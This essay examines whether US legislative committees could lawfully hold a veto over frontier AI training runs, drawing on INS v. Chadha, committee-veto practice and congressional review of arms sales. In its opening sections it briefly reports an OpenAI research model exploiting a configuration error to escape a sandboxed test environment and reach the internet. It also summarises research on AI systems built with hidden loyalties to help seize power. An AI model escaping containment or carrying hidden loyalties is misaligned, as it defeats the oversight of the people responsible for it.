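# Legislative Committees as Holders of a Veto over Frontier AI Training

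## What a legislative veto over AI training would be, and who decides now

A legislative veto over AI training would give a parliament, one of its chambers or one of its committees the legal power to stop a company from carrying out a large training run. No legislature appears to have this power. In the United States, home of the leading AI companies and of most proposals for controlling them, companies decide for themselves whether to start a run. During 2026, the executive branch gained a good deal of informal influence over which finished models reach the public. Congress has had little part in decisions about training or release.

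### Training runs and compute thresholds

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a program changes the weights slightly after each batch so that the model does better on the next one. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips.

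An outsider could stop a large training run because it needs so many chips in one or a few places. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip of the past few years, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a large run gets perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 2.9 million chip-days, which is a month on 100,000 chips or eight years on 1,000. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one site or a few sites with very fast links between them. A cluster of 100,000 draws well over 100 megawatts. Few companies can afford such a cluster and none can easily hide it, so an authority with legal power could find the building and order the work to stop. Developers save copies of the model during training, so a halted run can usually resume from the last copy, and a pause mostly means lost time and idle chips.

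Once a training run ends, the weights are a file that a thief can copy, and the company can use the model internally long before the public sees it. Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a letter in August from members of the House of Representatives about one such case, in which an OpenAI model escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. A veto over public release would not have prevented the escape. A veto over training would apply earlier, but legislators would have to judge a model that does not exist yet.

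A compute threshold is an amount of computation, counted in operations, above which a legal rule applies to a model. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk. President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office. His own order of June 2026 instead calls for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explained in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. A benchmark measures danger more directly than compute does, but testers need a model to run it on. A developer can estimate the operations in a training run beforehand, so compute is a usable trigger for a veto. It is still a crude one, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable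 model as training methods improve.

### Being told, being consulted, blocking and approving

Discussions of legislative control often run together four powers that do quite different things.

A right to be told requires a developer or an agency to notify legislators that a training run is about to start or that something has gone wrong, but the notice has no further legal effect. Much of what Congress was discussing in late 2026 is of this kind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, that would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones.

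Consultation lets another party respond before the developer decides, but the developer may still refuse that party's requests. How free the developer is to refuse depends on what else the party could do to it, which matters a great deal for the events of 2026.

If a committee has the power to block a training run, the run goes ahead unless legislators act in time, whereas if the run needs the committee's approval, it stays forbidden until they act. The two powers are easy to confuse because either can stop a run, but they have opposite effects when the committee deadlocks or its members go home to campaign. Such inaction is realistic. In September 2026, in the same week that warnings from industry leaders had produced a burst of urgency about AI in Congress, most members were about to leave Washington until after the November election, according to the NPR report in WYSO's *Congress is under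 pressure to act on AI*.

In American law, "legislative veto" has a narrower meaning. It is a form of blocking in which a statute lets the executive make a decision but allows one chamber, both chambers or a committee to cancel it without passing a new law. The Supreme Court held such vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Even without that ruling, a legislative veto could not currently apply to AI training, because no executive decision precedes a training run. Congress would first have to require a licence for large runs, so that there was an executive licensing decision to veto.

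### What a committee is

The US House has 435 members and the Senate 100, too many to examine every subject together, so each chamber divides its work among committees of a few dozen members or fewer. Party bodies choose most committees' members, and the full chamber ratifies the lists. The majority party ordinarily takes most of the seats and every chair. Seniority and standing with party leaders both count for a lot in choosing chairs. A chair decides which bills the committee takes up and which hearings it holds, and can usually issue subpoenas (legally binding demands for testimony or documents).

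A congressional committee can examine a bill, amend it and recommend it to its chamber, where every member has a vote, but it cannot make law itself. A committee veto would therefore give a few dozen people, or just their leaders, a power that the Constitution ordinarily reserves for both chambers and the president acting together. The advantage of a committee is that a small group can meet at short notice, build up expertise and keep secrets in a way that all 535 members of Congress cannot.

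It is far from clear which committee would hold the veto. In the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), the House Speaker and his deputy promised to act on the Trump administration's AI framework, along with the chairs of three committees that each had some claim to the subject (Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Science). Some Democrats have suggested a single new panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues relay a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction. Members outside the leadership have little influence in such matters. The August letter published by Rep. Casar's office asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with the heads of AI companies, which its signers could not call themselves.

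### Why give legislators a key

The argument for a legislative veto starts with who else might hold a veto. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, 2025), examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that do their work would remove that check. The paper identifies three routes: a leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally; someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others come to rely on; or a few people could have exclusive access to unmatched capabilities, for instance in hacking or weapons design. Heads of government and heads of AI companies are best placed to do any of this.

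If those are the two suspects, neither should decide alone whether to build the next, more powerful model. Legislators belong to neither group. They are elected by many different constituencies, and they include the opposition, whose members have good reason to raise the alarm if a president is gathering power. If the legislature were a keyholder, meaning a body that must consent before a large computation can run, anyone trying to seize power would have to win over people who stand to lose if he succeeds.

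In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner describes how an administration could abuse sole control. It could secretly class the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, as a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner, who works for a progressive advocacy group, presents both as hypotheticals. He wants Congress to be able to override a president who restricts a model. Unlike a training veto, this power would let AI through as well as check the president.

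The argument from power grabs also has a gap. A veto that stops the next model from being trained does not govern how a president or chief executive uses existing models, which may be enough for a power grab by the time legislators grow suspicious.

### The case against

Speaker Johnson took the opposing view in September 2026. In a CNN interview reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the developers to set the rules for AI and insisted that any regulation had to be a partnership with the companies. Two days later, according to WYSO, he said the companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and could do so themselves, and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Others object to any requirement for prior permission. Wayne Crews, in CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative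 but leaves room for overreach*, credited America's lead in AI to innovation rather than precautionary regulation.

Writing technical standards takes specialists, but legislators already make yes-or-no decisions on nuclear power and medicine after hearing from specialists. The engineers who know a training run best also work for the firm that profits from it. Both facts weaken Johnson's point about expertise as an argument over who should hold a veto. The objection still has force in practice because Congress has few independent specialists to consult. The main federal office for testing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and that,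 according to two former officials, its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A committee that relied on the center would therefore be getting its advice from the executive branch, which the committee is supposed to check.

The argument about competition with China is harder to answer. An American veto would not bind developers in China, and each month of delay at home would narrow whatever lead American companies have. How much this matters depends on how often legislators would use the veto, how long each delay would last, and whether one believes the training run is dangerous to whoever completes it first.

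Not all of Johnson's colleagues share his view. Common Dreams reported that ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to congressional leaders that same week to urge quick legislation on AI oversight and security.

### Who decides in late 2026

AI companies currently decide whether to train their models. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, tightened its security and resumed on 1 October. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The episode gives some support to Johnson, because OpenAI did slow itself down. But the public learned of the restart three weeks late, so a committee with two weeks to object would have missed its chance unless OpenAI had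 told it privately.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House began to look for a response. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing models before release, as is done with new medicines, but industry and other parts of the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order that Trump issued on 2 June set up voluntary testing instead. It included a disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, and "development" covers training.

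Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. According to the Center for American Progress, it removed the models from public access altogether. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch but was acting at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

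This was formally a consultation, but observers disagree about whether OpenAI could have refused, two weeks after what had happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement de facto licensing, and so does *What Should Be Done* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics. A White House official denied this in a July CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), saying that the White House does not approve releases. Two unnamed sources in the same report said that it was choosing which companies got access. The voluntary framework that the administration completed in August could settle the matter, but the administration had still not published it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

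Two things have changed since then, but neither gives anyone outside the companies a say over training. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord, promising internal controls to monitor models during training and after deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 3 December officials and companies set voluntary deadlines for it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027.

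The other change is the election. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. From January, the chairs can use subpoenas to compel companies to provide information. They would need a new law to gain the power to stop a training run, and Trump could refuse to sign it.

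### Four tests

The best evidence of how a veto over AI training would work comes from legislators' attempts to control other secret, fast or dangerous activities, from covert operations to nuclear power. Four questions apply to each attempt.

A court may strike down a legislature's veto if the constitution doesn't allow the legislature to hold one, and a company with billions of dollars invested in a training run has good reason to sue.

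It is unclear whether legislators could act fast enough to veto a training run. A run may last one to three months, and the developer can start it on any day of the year. Legislators would have to learn of it, understand it and decide before it ends, even during a recess.

A committee with a veto would need to be able to keep secrets. To judge a training run, its members need to see test results, unpatched security flaws and perhaps the model's design. Rivals and foreign intelligence services would like to have all of this information, and a developer that expects leaks will share as little as it can.

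The argument for a legislative veto depends on legislators being separate from the president, so it may not hold when one party controls the White House and both chambers of Congress. In March 2026, when Republicans controlled all three, the three House chairs endorsed the president's AI framework on the day he released it.

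## INS v. Chadha and the committee vetoes that outlived it

Legality is the easiest of the four tests to apply in the United States. A court would almost certainly strike down a law that let a committee cancel a company's permission to train a model, following the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case. Yet Congress has passed hundreds of committee veto provisions since then, and federal agencies mostly obey them.

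### One student's deportation

Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), then the federal immigration agency, moved to deport him. The law let the Attorney General suspend the deportation of people who had lived in the country for seven years, had good moral character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. In June 1974 an immigration judge, acting for the Attorney General, found that Chadha met all three conditions and suspended his deportation.

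The Attorney General had to report every suspension to Congress, and either chamber could then cancel it by passing a resolution before the end of its next session. The other chamber and the president had no say. If neither chamber acted, the person could stay.

Congress had reached this arrangement by trial and error. Before 1940, someone in Chadha's position could stay only if Congress passed a private bill for that person, and a congressman complained in 1937 that the House had spent more than five hours on four such bills without finishing any. In 1940 Congress let the Attorney General suspend deportations unless both chambers objected. In 1948 it began requiring both chambers to approve each suspension. Within a year the House Judiciary Committee reported that it could not cope with thousands of cases, and in 1952 Congress adopted the one-chamber veto. Very large AI training runs are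 few, so they would not overwhelm a committee in the same way.

The House used its veto over Chadha carelessly, effectively leaving the decision to a subcommittee chair. Congress had had the report for about a year and a half when Representative Eilberg, who chaired the immigration subcommittee, introduced a resolution against Chadha and five other people on 12 December 1975. The House passed it four days later, just before the deadline, with no debate and no recorded vote. Members had no printed text, only Eilberg's word that his committee had reviewed 340 cases and that these six people did not meet the legal requirements. A year earlier, he had let a colleague believe that a similar resolution confirmed the Attorney General's decisions when it overruled them.

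An immigration judge then ordered Chadha's deportation. Chadha challenged the veto in court. The INS agreed with him that the veto was unconstitutional, but would have deported him if the courts had not stepped in. He won in a federal appeals court in 1980 and in the Supreme Court in June 1983, seven and a half years after the House vote.

### Why the majority treated the veto as legislation

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of the nine justices, started from the Constitution's procedure for making a law. The House and the Senate must both pass a bill, a requirement known as bicameralism, and then present it to the president. The president can sign it or refuse, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a refusal. Congress must also present any "order, resolution, or vote" that needs both chambers. The framers added those words after James Madison warned that Congress might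 avoid the president's veto by calling a law something else.

Much of what a chamber does is not lawmaking, so Burger needed a test for what is. He asked whether the House's action had the "purpose and effect of altering the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside Congress. It did, because Chadha had been allowed to stay and the resolution required the Attorney General to deport him. Burger also reasoned that, without the veto clause, Congress could have forced the deportation only by passing a law, if at all. The resolution was therefore legislative and had to go through the procedure for passing a law.

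Congress had chosen, by law, to let the Attorney General decide these cases, and the Supreme Court held that Congress had to abide by that choice until it changed the law. Burger also pointed out that the Constitution names the occasions on which one chamber can act alone with binding force, such as the Senate's votes on treaties and appointments, and that cancelling an executive decision is not one of them. Congress had found the veto useful, writing 295 such procedures into statutes between 1932 and 1975, and its defenders stressed that usefulness. Burger was willing to grant that the veto was useful, but he thought this had no bearing on whether it was constitutional.

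The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Suppose Congress requires a licence for training runs above a compute threshold, an agency grants one, and a committee votes to cancel it. The vote takes away the company's legal right to train. The committee's position is even weaker than the House's was in Chadha's case, because not even one full chamber has voted. A law that forbade a run until the committee approved it would have the same problem, because the committee's vote would still settle what the company may legally do.

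### Powell's narrower ground and the ban on bills of attainder

Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win, but he worried that the majority's reasoning would invalidate every legislative veto in hundreds of statutes. He preferred to rule that the House had acted as a court, because it had decided the cases of six particular people rather than making a general rule. The House had found that they failed to meet conditions that an immigration judge had found they met, and it gave them no hearing or lawyer. Powell compared this to one chamber of Congress declaring someone guilty of a crime after a court had acquitted him.

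A vote on one company's training run would look much like this. The committee would study a single developer's test results and security and decide whether they were good enough, as a regulator or judge does when applying a standard to a case. The developer would want to see the evidence against it and answer it before an impartial body. Powell also thought voters can hold Congress to account most easily when it writes general rules. In a vote on one firm, members might want to help a competitor in their own state, and outsiders would struggle to prove it, especially if the evidence was secret.

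A committee could meet part of Powell's objection by publishing standards and holding hearings, though its veto would still fail under the majority's reasoning. The objection matters more if Congress passes an Act to stop one named company's training run, which would satisfy bicameralism and presentment but still single out one party. The majority twice declined to say whether Congress could deport a named individual by law. It cited Attorney General Robert Jackson, who protested to Congress in 1940 that a bill to deport one man would break with American tradition.

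The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or an identifiable group without a trial. Powell cited this rule as evidence that the framers feared trial by legislature. The rule adds little to the case against a committee veto, which is unconstitutional anyway. It could matter if Congress passed an Act aimed at one developer, but the developer would have to show that the law was a punishment, which would be hard if Congress had ordered a temporary stop to prevent future harm. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar claim by Kaspersky, a Russian security firm whose products Congress had banned federal agencies from using. The judges saw the ban as a precaution. A rule for every run above a compute threshold would be safer still, provided that Congress did not set the threshold to catch a single firm.

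### White's defence of the veto

Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that the ruling doomed nearly 200 statutory provisions, including ones on war powers, arms sales and nuclear exports. Without the veto, he argued, Congress had two bad options: trying to write laws detailed enough for every future circumstance, or handing broad power to the executive and losing control of how officials used it.

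History supported White, since presidents had often accepted the veto because Congress would not otherwise have given them the power they wanted. In 1929 Herbert Hoover asked Congress for authority to reorganise the government and proposed that Congress be able to review his plans. Over the following decades presidents submitted 115 reorganisation plans under laws of this kind, and Congress blocked 23.

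White also thought the majority was inconsistent. Agencies constantly issue rules that bind the public without a vote in either chamber. If the Constitution permits that, he saw no reason it should forbid a chamber to cancel a rule. The majority replied that an agency acts within limits set by a law, and that courts can enforce those limits. No court reviews whether a chamber had good reasons for its veto.

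White's dilemma applies fairly well to AI. Nobody drafting a law today can list the test results that should stop a training run three years from now, so Congress would have to give some agency wide discretion, and the legislative veto was its main tool for supervising such discretion. But White's account offers little support for committee vetoes, since presidents in the quarter-century after the Second World War went along with vetoes by one or both chambers while regularly denouncing those held by committees.

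### Attempts to get round the ruling

Later cases ruled out most of the alternatives. Two weeks after *Chadha*, in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council*, the justices upheld lower-court decisions against two more vetoes. One let a single chamber cancel gas-pricing rules. The other let both chambers together cancel Federal Trade Commission rules, and it failed because the president still had no part in it. The commission is an independent agency, which the president controls less than a department, so putting AI licensing in such an agency would not save a veto. In 1982, the appeals court in Washington had already struck down a committee veto over reorganisations of the federal housing department.

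*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a deficit-reduction law that required the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to work out spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. Because Congress could remove the Comptroller General from office, the justices treated him as its agent and held that he could not execute the law. Under this ruling, Congress could set up an office of AI experts to advise its members, but it could not let that office decide which training runs go ahead.

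The closest precedent for putting legislators on a licensing board is *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). In 1986 Congress transferred Washington's two airports to a regional authority and created a review board of nine members of Congress who could veto the authority's major decisions. The law described them as serving "in their individual capacities" on behalf of airport users, though eight of the nine had to come from the committees on transport and appropriations. A residents' group concerned about aircraft noise sued over a plan to expand National Airport. The Supreme Court held the arrangement unconstitutional, even though the board had voted not to block the plan.

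Congress then replaced the board's veto with a power to make recommendations. If the authority rejected one, it had to report to Congress and wait 60 days before acting. Only days when Congress was in session counted, so the wait could last six months. In *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994), the appeals court in Washington struck this down too, reasoning that the power to delay the authority's actions was a way to coerce it. Congress abolished the board two years later.

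*Hechinger* matters a good deal for AI because a six-month delay is longer than most large training runs. However, two other appeals courts have upheld a law that pauses a federal contract while the Comptroller General considers a losing bidder's complaint. Under that law, an outsider triggers the pause, its length is limited, and the contracting agency can override it when the work is urgent. The Supreme Court has never said exactly which delays of this kind are allowed, according to *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research office.

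A committee that could choose which training runs to pause would look more like the airport board than the contract scheme. A fixed wait for every large run would be much easier to defend constitutionally, because Burger's opinion approved of report-and-wait rules, under which an agency notifies Congress and then waits a set time before acting so that Congress can pass a law.

### What survives when the veto falls

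When a court strikes down one clause of a statute, it has to decide whether the rest can stand, a question lawyers call severability. Courts ask whether Congress would have passed the rest without the invalid clause, and whether what remains works on its own. The immigration law in Chadha's case contained a sentence preserving the rest of the Act if any part proved invalid. The majority relied on that sentence, so the Attorney General kept the power to suspend deportations, no longer subject to a legislative veto.

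Justice William Rehnquist objected that Congress would not have given the Attorney General this power without the veto, so both should fall together. But in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the Supreme Court again removed a veto and kept the rest of the law, and lower courts have generally done the same. The main exception is *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987), which concerned a law that let the president delay spending unless one chamber objected. The appeals court in Washington concluded that Congress would never have granted that power without the veto, and struck down both.

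For AI, severability could produce the concentration of power that a committee veto is meant to prevent. Suppose members of Congress agree to a licensing law only because a committee can overrule the president. If a developer sues and the court strikes down the veto but keeps the licences, the president alone controls every large training run.

Congress could guard against this by stating that the licensing system ends if a court strikes down the veto. But then one successful lawsuit would free every developer from licensing, which gives them all a stronger reason to sue. Under the 1986 airports law, by contrast, if a court stopped the review board from acting, the airport authority lost the power to make any decision the board would have reviewed. A similar clause for AI would block new large training runs until Congress fixed the law. This would make suing less attractive, though it is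 uncertain whether a court would enforce the clause against private companies.

### Why committee vetoes survived

Congress reacted to the 1983 ruling with "near panic", in the words of one senator. It rewrote some statutes to use joint resolutions, which both chambers must pass and the president can veto, but it also kept writing committee vetoes into law. In *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005), Louis Fisher of the Congressional Research Service counted more than 400 new legislative vetoes, most of them held by committees. One spending law for 2002 contained 20.

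In a later survey, which the Congressional Research Service cites, Fisher put the total at nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013. That figure appears to count clauses again each time Congress repeats them in an annual spending law, so it overstates the number of separate arrangements. The practice continues, though. The appropriations law for 2026 requires approval from the House and Senate Appropriations Committees for certain charges to a government fund.

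Presidents usually sign these laws and object in a signing statement, a written comment issued along with the signature. They were objecting to committee vetoes before the ruling. In 1955 Dwight Eisenhower said the executive would treat a committee veto in a defence spending law as invalid unless a court decided otherwise. Gerald Ford called one "a complete nullity". Jimmy Carter said in 1978 that he would treat nearly all legislative vetoes as report-and-wait rules, so his officials would notify Congress, wait and then go ahead even if a committee objected. Since 1983 presidents have also been able to cite the Supreme Court, and in their statements they commonly treat a requirement to get approval as only a requirement to notify.

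Agencies often behave differently from what these statements suggest. A president can object once and move on, but an agency's officials return to the same committees every year for money and for permission to spend it flexibly. The Defense Department has a standard form for requesting a committee's prior approval to move funds between programmes. It waits for a letter from each committee concerned and, if they approve different amounts, uses the lowest figure.

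### NASA's bargain with the Appropriations Committees

The best-documented dispute began in 1984. For about four years, NASA's annual funding law had capped spending on particular programmes but let the agency exceed the caps if the Appropriations Committees agreed, and this had worked well. Then President Reagan signed a funding law with seven committee-approval clauses and announced that he would carry it out in line with the *Chadha* ruling. This implied that agencies would inform the committees but would not need their approval.

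The House Appropriations Committee threatened to repeal its veto, along with NASA's authority to exceed the limits, rather than defend the veto in court, as Fisher recounted in the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005). NASA dreaded this because it would then have needed an Act of Congress, as the ruling required, whenever a programme ran into technical trouble and cost more than planned.

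James Beggs, who ran NASA, wrote to the committees on 9 August 1984 with a compromise. Congress would remove the approval procedure from the law and move the limits to the accompanying explanatory report, which has no legal force. In return, NASA promised not to exceed the limits without the committees' prior approval. The committees kept their control, and there was no longer a veto clause for a court to strike down. They could not sue NASA for breaking its promise, but they could put the limits back into the next year's law.

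In 1987 the White House budget director objected to a committee veto over transfers between the foreign aid agency's accounts. The House Appropriations Committee threatened to remove the agency's authority to make any transfers, and the administration backed down. The budget director repeated his objection the next year, and Congress removed the authority. Under a compromise in 1989, the agency could make transfers if it notified the committees and waited 15 days. It could legally ignore a committee's objection, but it risked losing its authority again if it did.

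Courts have tolerated informal deals of this kind. One federal agency's regulations allowed it to sell surplus government property after 35 days if the congressional committees had made no adverse comment. In *City of Alexandria v. United States* (1984), an appeals court found nothing unconstitutional in an agency choosing to defer to a committee in this way. In 1989 Secretary of State James Baker went further and agreed that aid to the Contras, the rebels in Nicaragua, would stop after November unless congressional leaders and several committees sent letters approving it. Four members of Congress sued, but a judge dismissed the case, partly because they had suffered no personal injury and so lacked standing to sue. A developer whose training run the government had stopped would have standing.

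### Committee control over training, by law and by custom

A US court would strike down any law that gives a committee, its chair or a board of legislators the final say over a training run, whether they exercise it by blocking the run or by withholding approval. A power to pause particular runs would probably fail as well. A developer would not need to wait seven years for relief, as Chadha did, because it could ask a judge for an emergency order and cite settled precedent. Congress could lawfully require notice and a uniform waiting period for every large run. If a committee's objection during that period stopped a run, it would do so through custom rather than legal force.

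Such a custom is hard to establish while no agency licenses training. The NASA bargain worked because the agency wanted flexibility that only Congress could give it, and had to ask for money every year. AI companies don't depend on annual appropriations for permission to train. If Congress created a licensing agency, its head could make a promise like Beggs's and withhold any licence that the committee's leaders opposed.

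*City of Alexandria* suggests that this promise would be lawful, but it might not hold up if a developer challenged a particular refusal. A licensing law would probably set conditions, and a developer that met them could argue that the agency had refused for a reason the law did not allow. The agency would have to judge for itself that the run was too dangerous, even if a committee's warning had prompted it to look. The president could also order the agency to ignore the committee, much as the budget director tried to do with foreign aid.

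A developer could instead promise a committee that it would give notice and wait. *Chadha* does not prevent a private company from agreeing to this, and one that faced subpoenas or the prospect of a stricter law might well agree. The committee would have much less power over the developer than the Appropriations Committees had over NASA. Those committees could punish a breach in the next year's funding law, but a developer that broke its promise could finish training its model before Congress passed anything.

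## Review of arms sales and AI chip exports by joint resolution

Since the *Chadha* ruling, the usual lawful substitute for a legislative veto has been the joint resolution of disapproval. The executive notifies Congress of a decision and waits a set time. The decision then stands unless Congress passes a resolution against it, and the president can veto that resolution. The procedure is best known for its use on arms sales, but Congress has never stopped a sale with it. The leaders of two committees have had more success by quietly asking the State Department to delay sales. In 2026, members of both parties tried to apply the arms-sale procedure to exports of chips used to train AI models.

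### How Congress reviews an arms sale

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the executive to notify Congress formally before it agrees to a large arms sale to a foreign government or licenses a company to make one. The executive must then wait 30 calendar days, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other close allies. If Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval in that time, the sale can't go ahead.

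Under ordinary Senate procedure, a minority could prolong debate past the deadline, because ending debate usually takes 60 votes. The Act therefore gives these resolutions a fast track in the Senate. If the Foreign Relations Committee has not acted on a resolution within ten days (five for close allies), a supporter can ask the full Senate to take it away from the committee. The rules limit debate, and a simple majority can pass the resolution.

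The House has no equivalent way to bypass its Foreign Affairs Committee. A resolution gets priority only after the committee sends it to the full chamber, so a committee whose leaders favour a sale can usually protect it by doing nothing, whereas a committee veto would be a power to block the sale.

The president can skip the wait by certifying that an emergency requires an immediate sale. He has to give Congress his reasons, but members who find them unconvincing have no remedy except to pass a law.

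Until 1986 Congress could block a sale by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but do not send to the president. It came close in 1981, when President Reagan proposed to sell radar planes to Saudi Arabia. The House voted against the sale by 301 to 111, but the Senate rejected the resolution by 48 to 52. If three of the 52 had switched sides, Congress would have blocked the sale without Reagan's consent. Because of *Chadha*, Congress amended the Act in February 1986 to require a joint resolution.

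### Majorities that did not stop a sale

The new rule mattered within three months. Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia missiles worth about $354 million, and in May 1986 the Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62. Under the old rule, those votes would have blocked the sale. Reagan vetoed the resolution, after dropping 800 shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package because critics feared terrorists would get them. In June the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of the required two-thirds, so the sale went ahead without the Stingers.

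In May 2019 the Trump administration used the emergency waiver to proceed with 22 sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, citing a threat from Iran. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 in June, two of them by 53 to 45 and the other 20 together by 51 to 45. The House took up three of the resolutions in July and passed two by 238 to 190 and one by 237 to 190. Trump vetoed all three. The Senate voted 45 to 40, 45 to 39 and 46 to 41 to override him, short of the two-thirds majority required each time. With 85 senators voting, the first override needed 57 votes, 12 more than it received.

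Most attempts fail much earlier. In July 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders forced a vote on blocking a sale of assault rifles to Israel and lost 27 to 70. None of the disapproval resolutions introduced under the Act, about 300 by the count in Joe Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), has blocked a sale.

This record is partly due to Congress agreeing with most arms sales. It also understates the procedure's influence, since officials may drop or shrink a sale that they expect to cause a fight, as Reagan did with the Stingers. But the 1986 and 2019 cases show that majorities in both chambers are not enough to block a sale when the president is determined to make it.

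The same problem would arise if a federal agency licensed large training runs and Congress could overrule it by joint resolution. A president who opposed a run could have the agency refuse the licence without involving Congress. Congress would need the resolution only when the president wanted the run to go ahead, and then he would veto it. The argument for giving legislators a veto over training rests on that situation, in which a president and a company both want a model that others think dangerous.

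### The informal hold

Most of the bargaining over arms sales happens before the formal notice. Under a practice that began in 1976, the State Department confidentially tells the two foreign affairs committees about a planned sale. According to Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, this stage typically lasts 20 to 40 days, depending on the weapon and the buyer. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and look into who will use the weapons and why.

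The chair and senior minority member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and their counterparts on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, can each then place a hold on the sale. During a hold, the department "generally will not formally notify an arms transfer", according to a 2020 report by its inspector general. No law requires the department to wait. A hold has no fixed end, so a single member can delay a sale for far longer than the 30 days the law gives the full Congress to review it.

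The hold is the closest thing in American practice to a working committee veto over individual decisions about dangerous technology. It has sometimes blocked sales for years. Senator Bob Menendez, who led the Democrats on the Senate committee, refused to clear F-16 fighters for Turkey. The State Department formally notified Congress of the sale only in January 2024, after Menendez had given up the chair and Turkey had approved Sweden's entry into NATO. Later that year, the Biden administration waited months until Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Ben Cardin agreed to an $18 billion sale of F-15s to Israel.

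Khawam attributes the custom to its benefits for both branches. The State Department avoids a public dispute that could damage relations with the buyer, and avoids provoking Congress into passing stricter laws. After the 2019 emergency sales, for instance, members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency waiver. Congress gets a say without holding a floor vote on every disputed sale.

An administration can ignore a hold when it no longer values these benefits. Menendez had been holding up bomb sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates for about a year when Trump's officials used the emergency waiver in 2019. In February 2025 the second Trump administration formally notified Congress of about $8 billion in arms for Israel despite a hold by Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee. The notification started the statutory review period without his agreement, so the administration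 did not need the waiver. In January 2026 it announced more than $6 billion in further sales to Israel. Meeks said officials had told him only an hour beforehand that they would go ahead without waiting for the committee.

In all these cases a senior Democrat placed the hold under a Republican president. The minority party's holds were weakest when the president's party controlled at least one chamber and he had little to fear from its committees. Giving the minority two of the four holds therefore protects less against partisan capture than it appears to, even though the president's allies can't remove an objection just by winning an election. A Democratic administration did wait for Meeks when his party was in the minority in the House. The custom seems to depend more on whether the president cares about the objector than on how many seats the objector's party holds.

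The hold also invites bribery, because one person can block or release a deal worth billions of dollars without a public vote or a published reason. In 2024 a jury convicted Menendez of taking bribes, including gold bars, and of acting as an agent for Egypt. Part of the case was that he had passed word to Egyptian officials that he was about to sign off on a sale of tank ammunition. A hold over training runs would be at least as valuable, both to the developer and to rivals who wanted a run delayed. Requiring two or three leaders to join in a hold, and publishing their names afterwards, would reduce the risk but make the process somewhat slower.

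### The AI OVERWATCH Act

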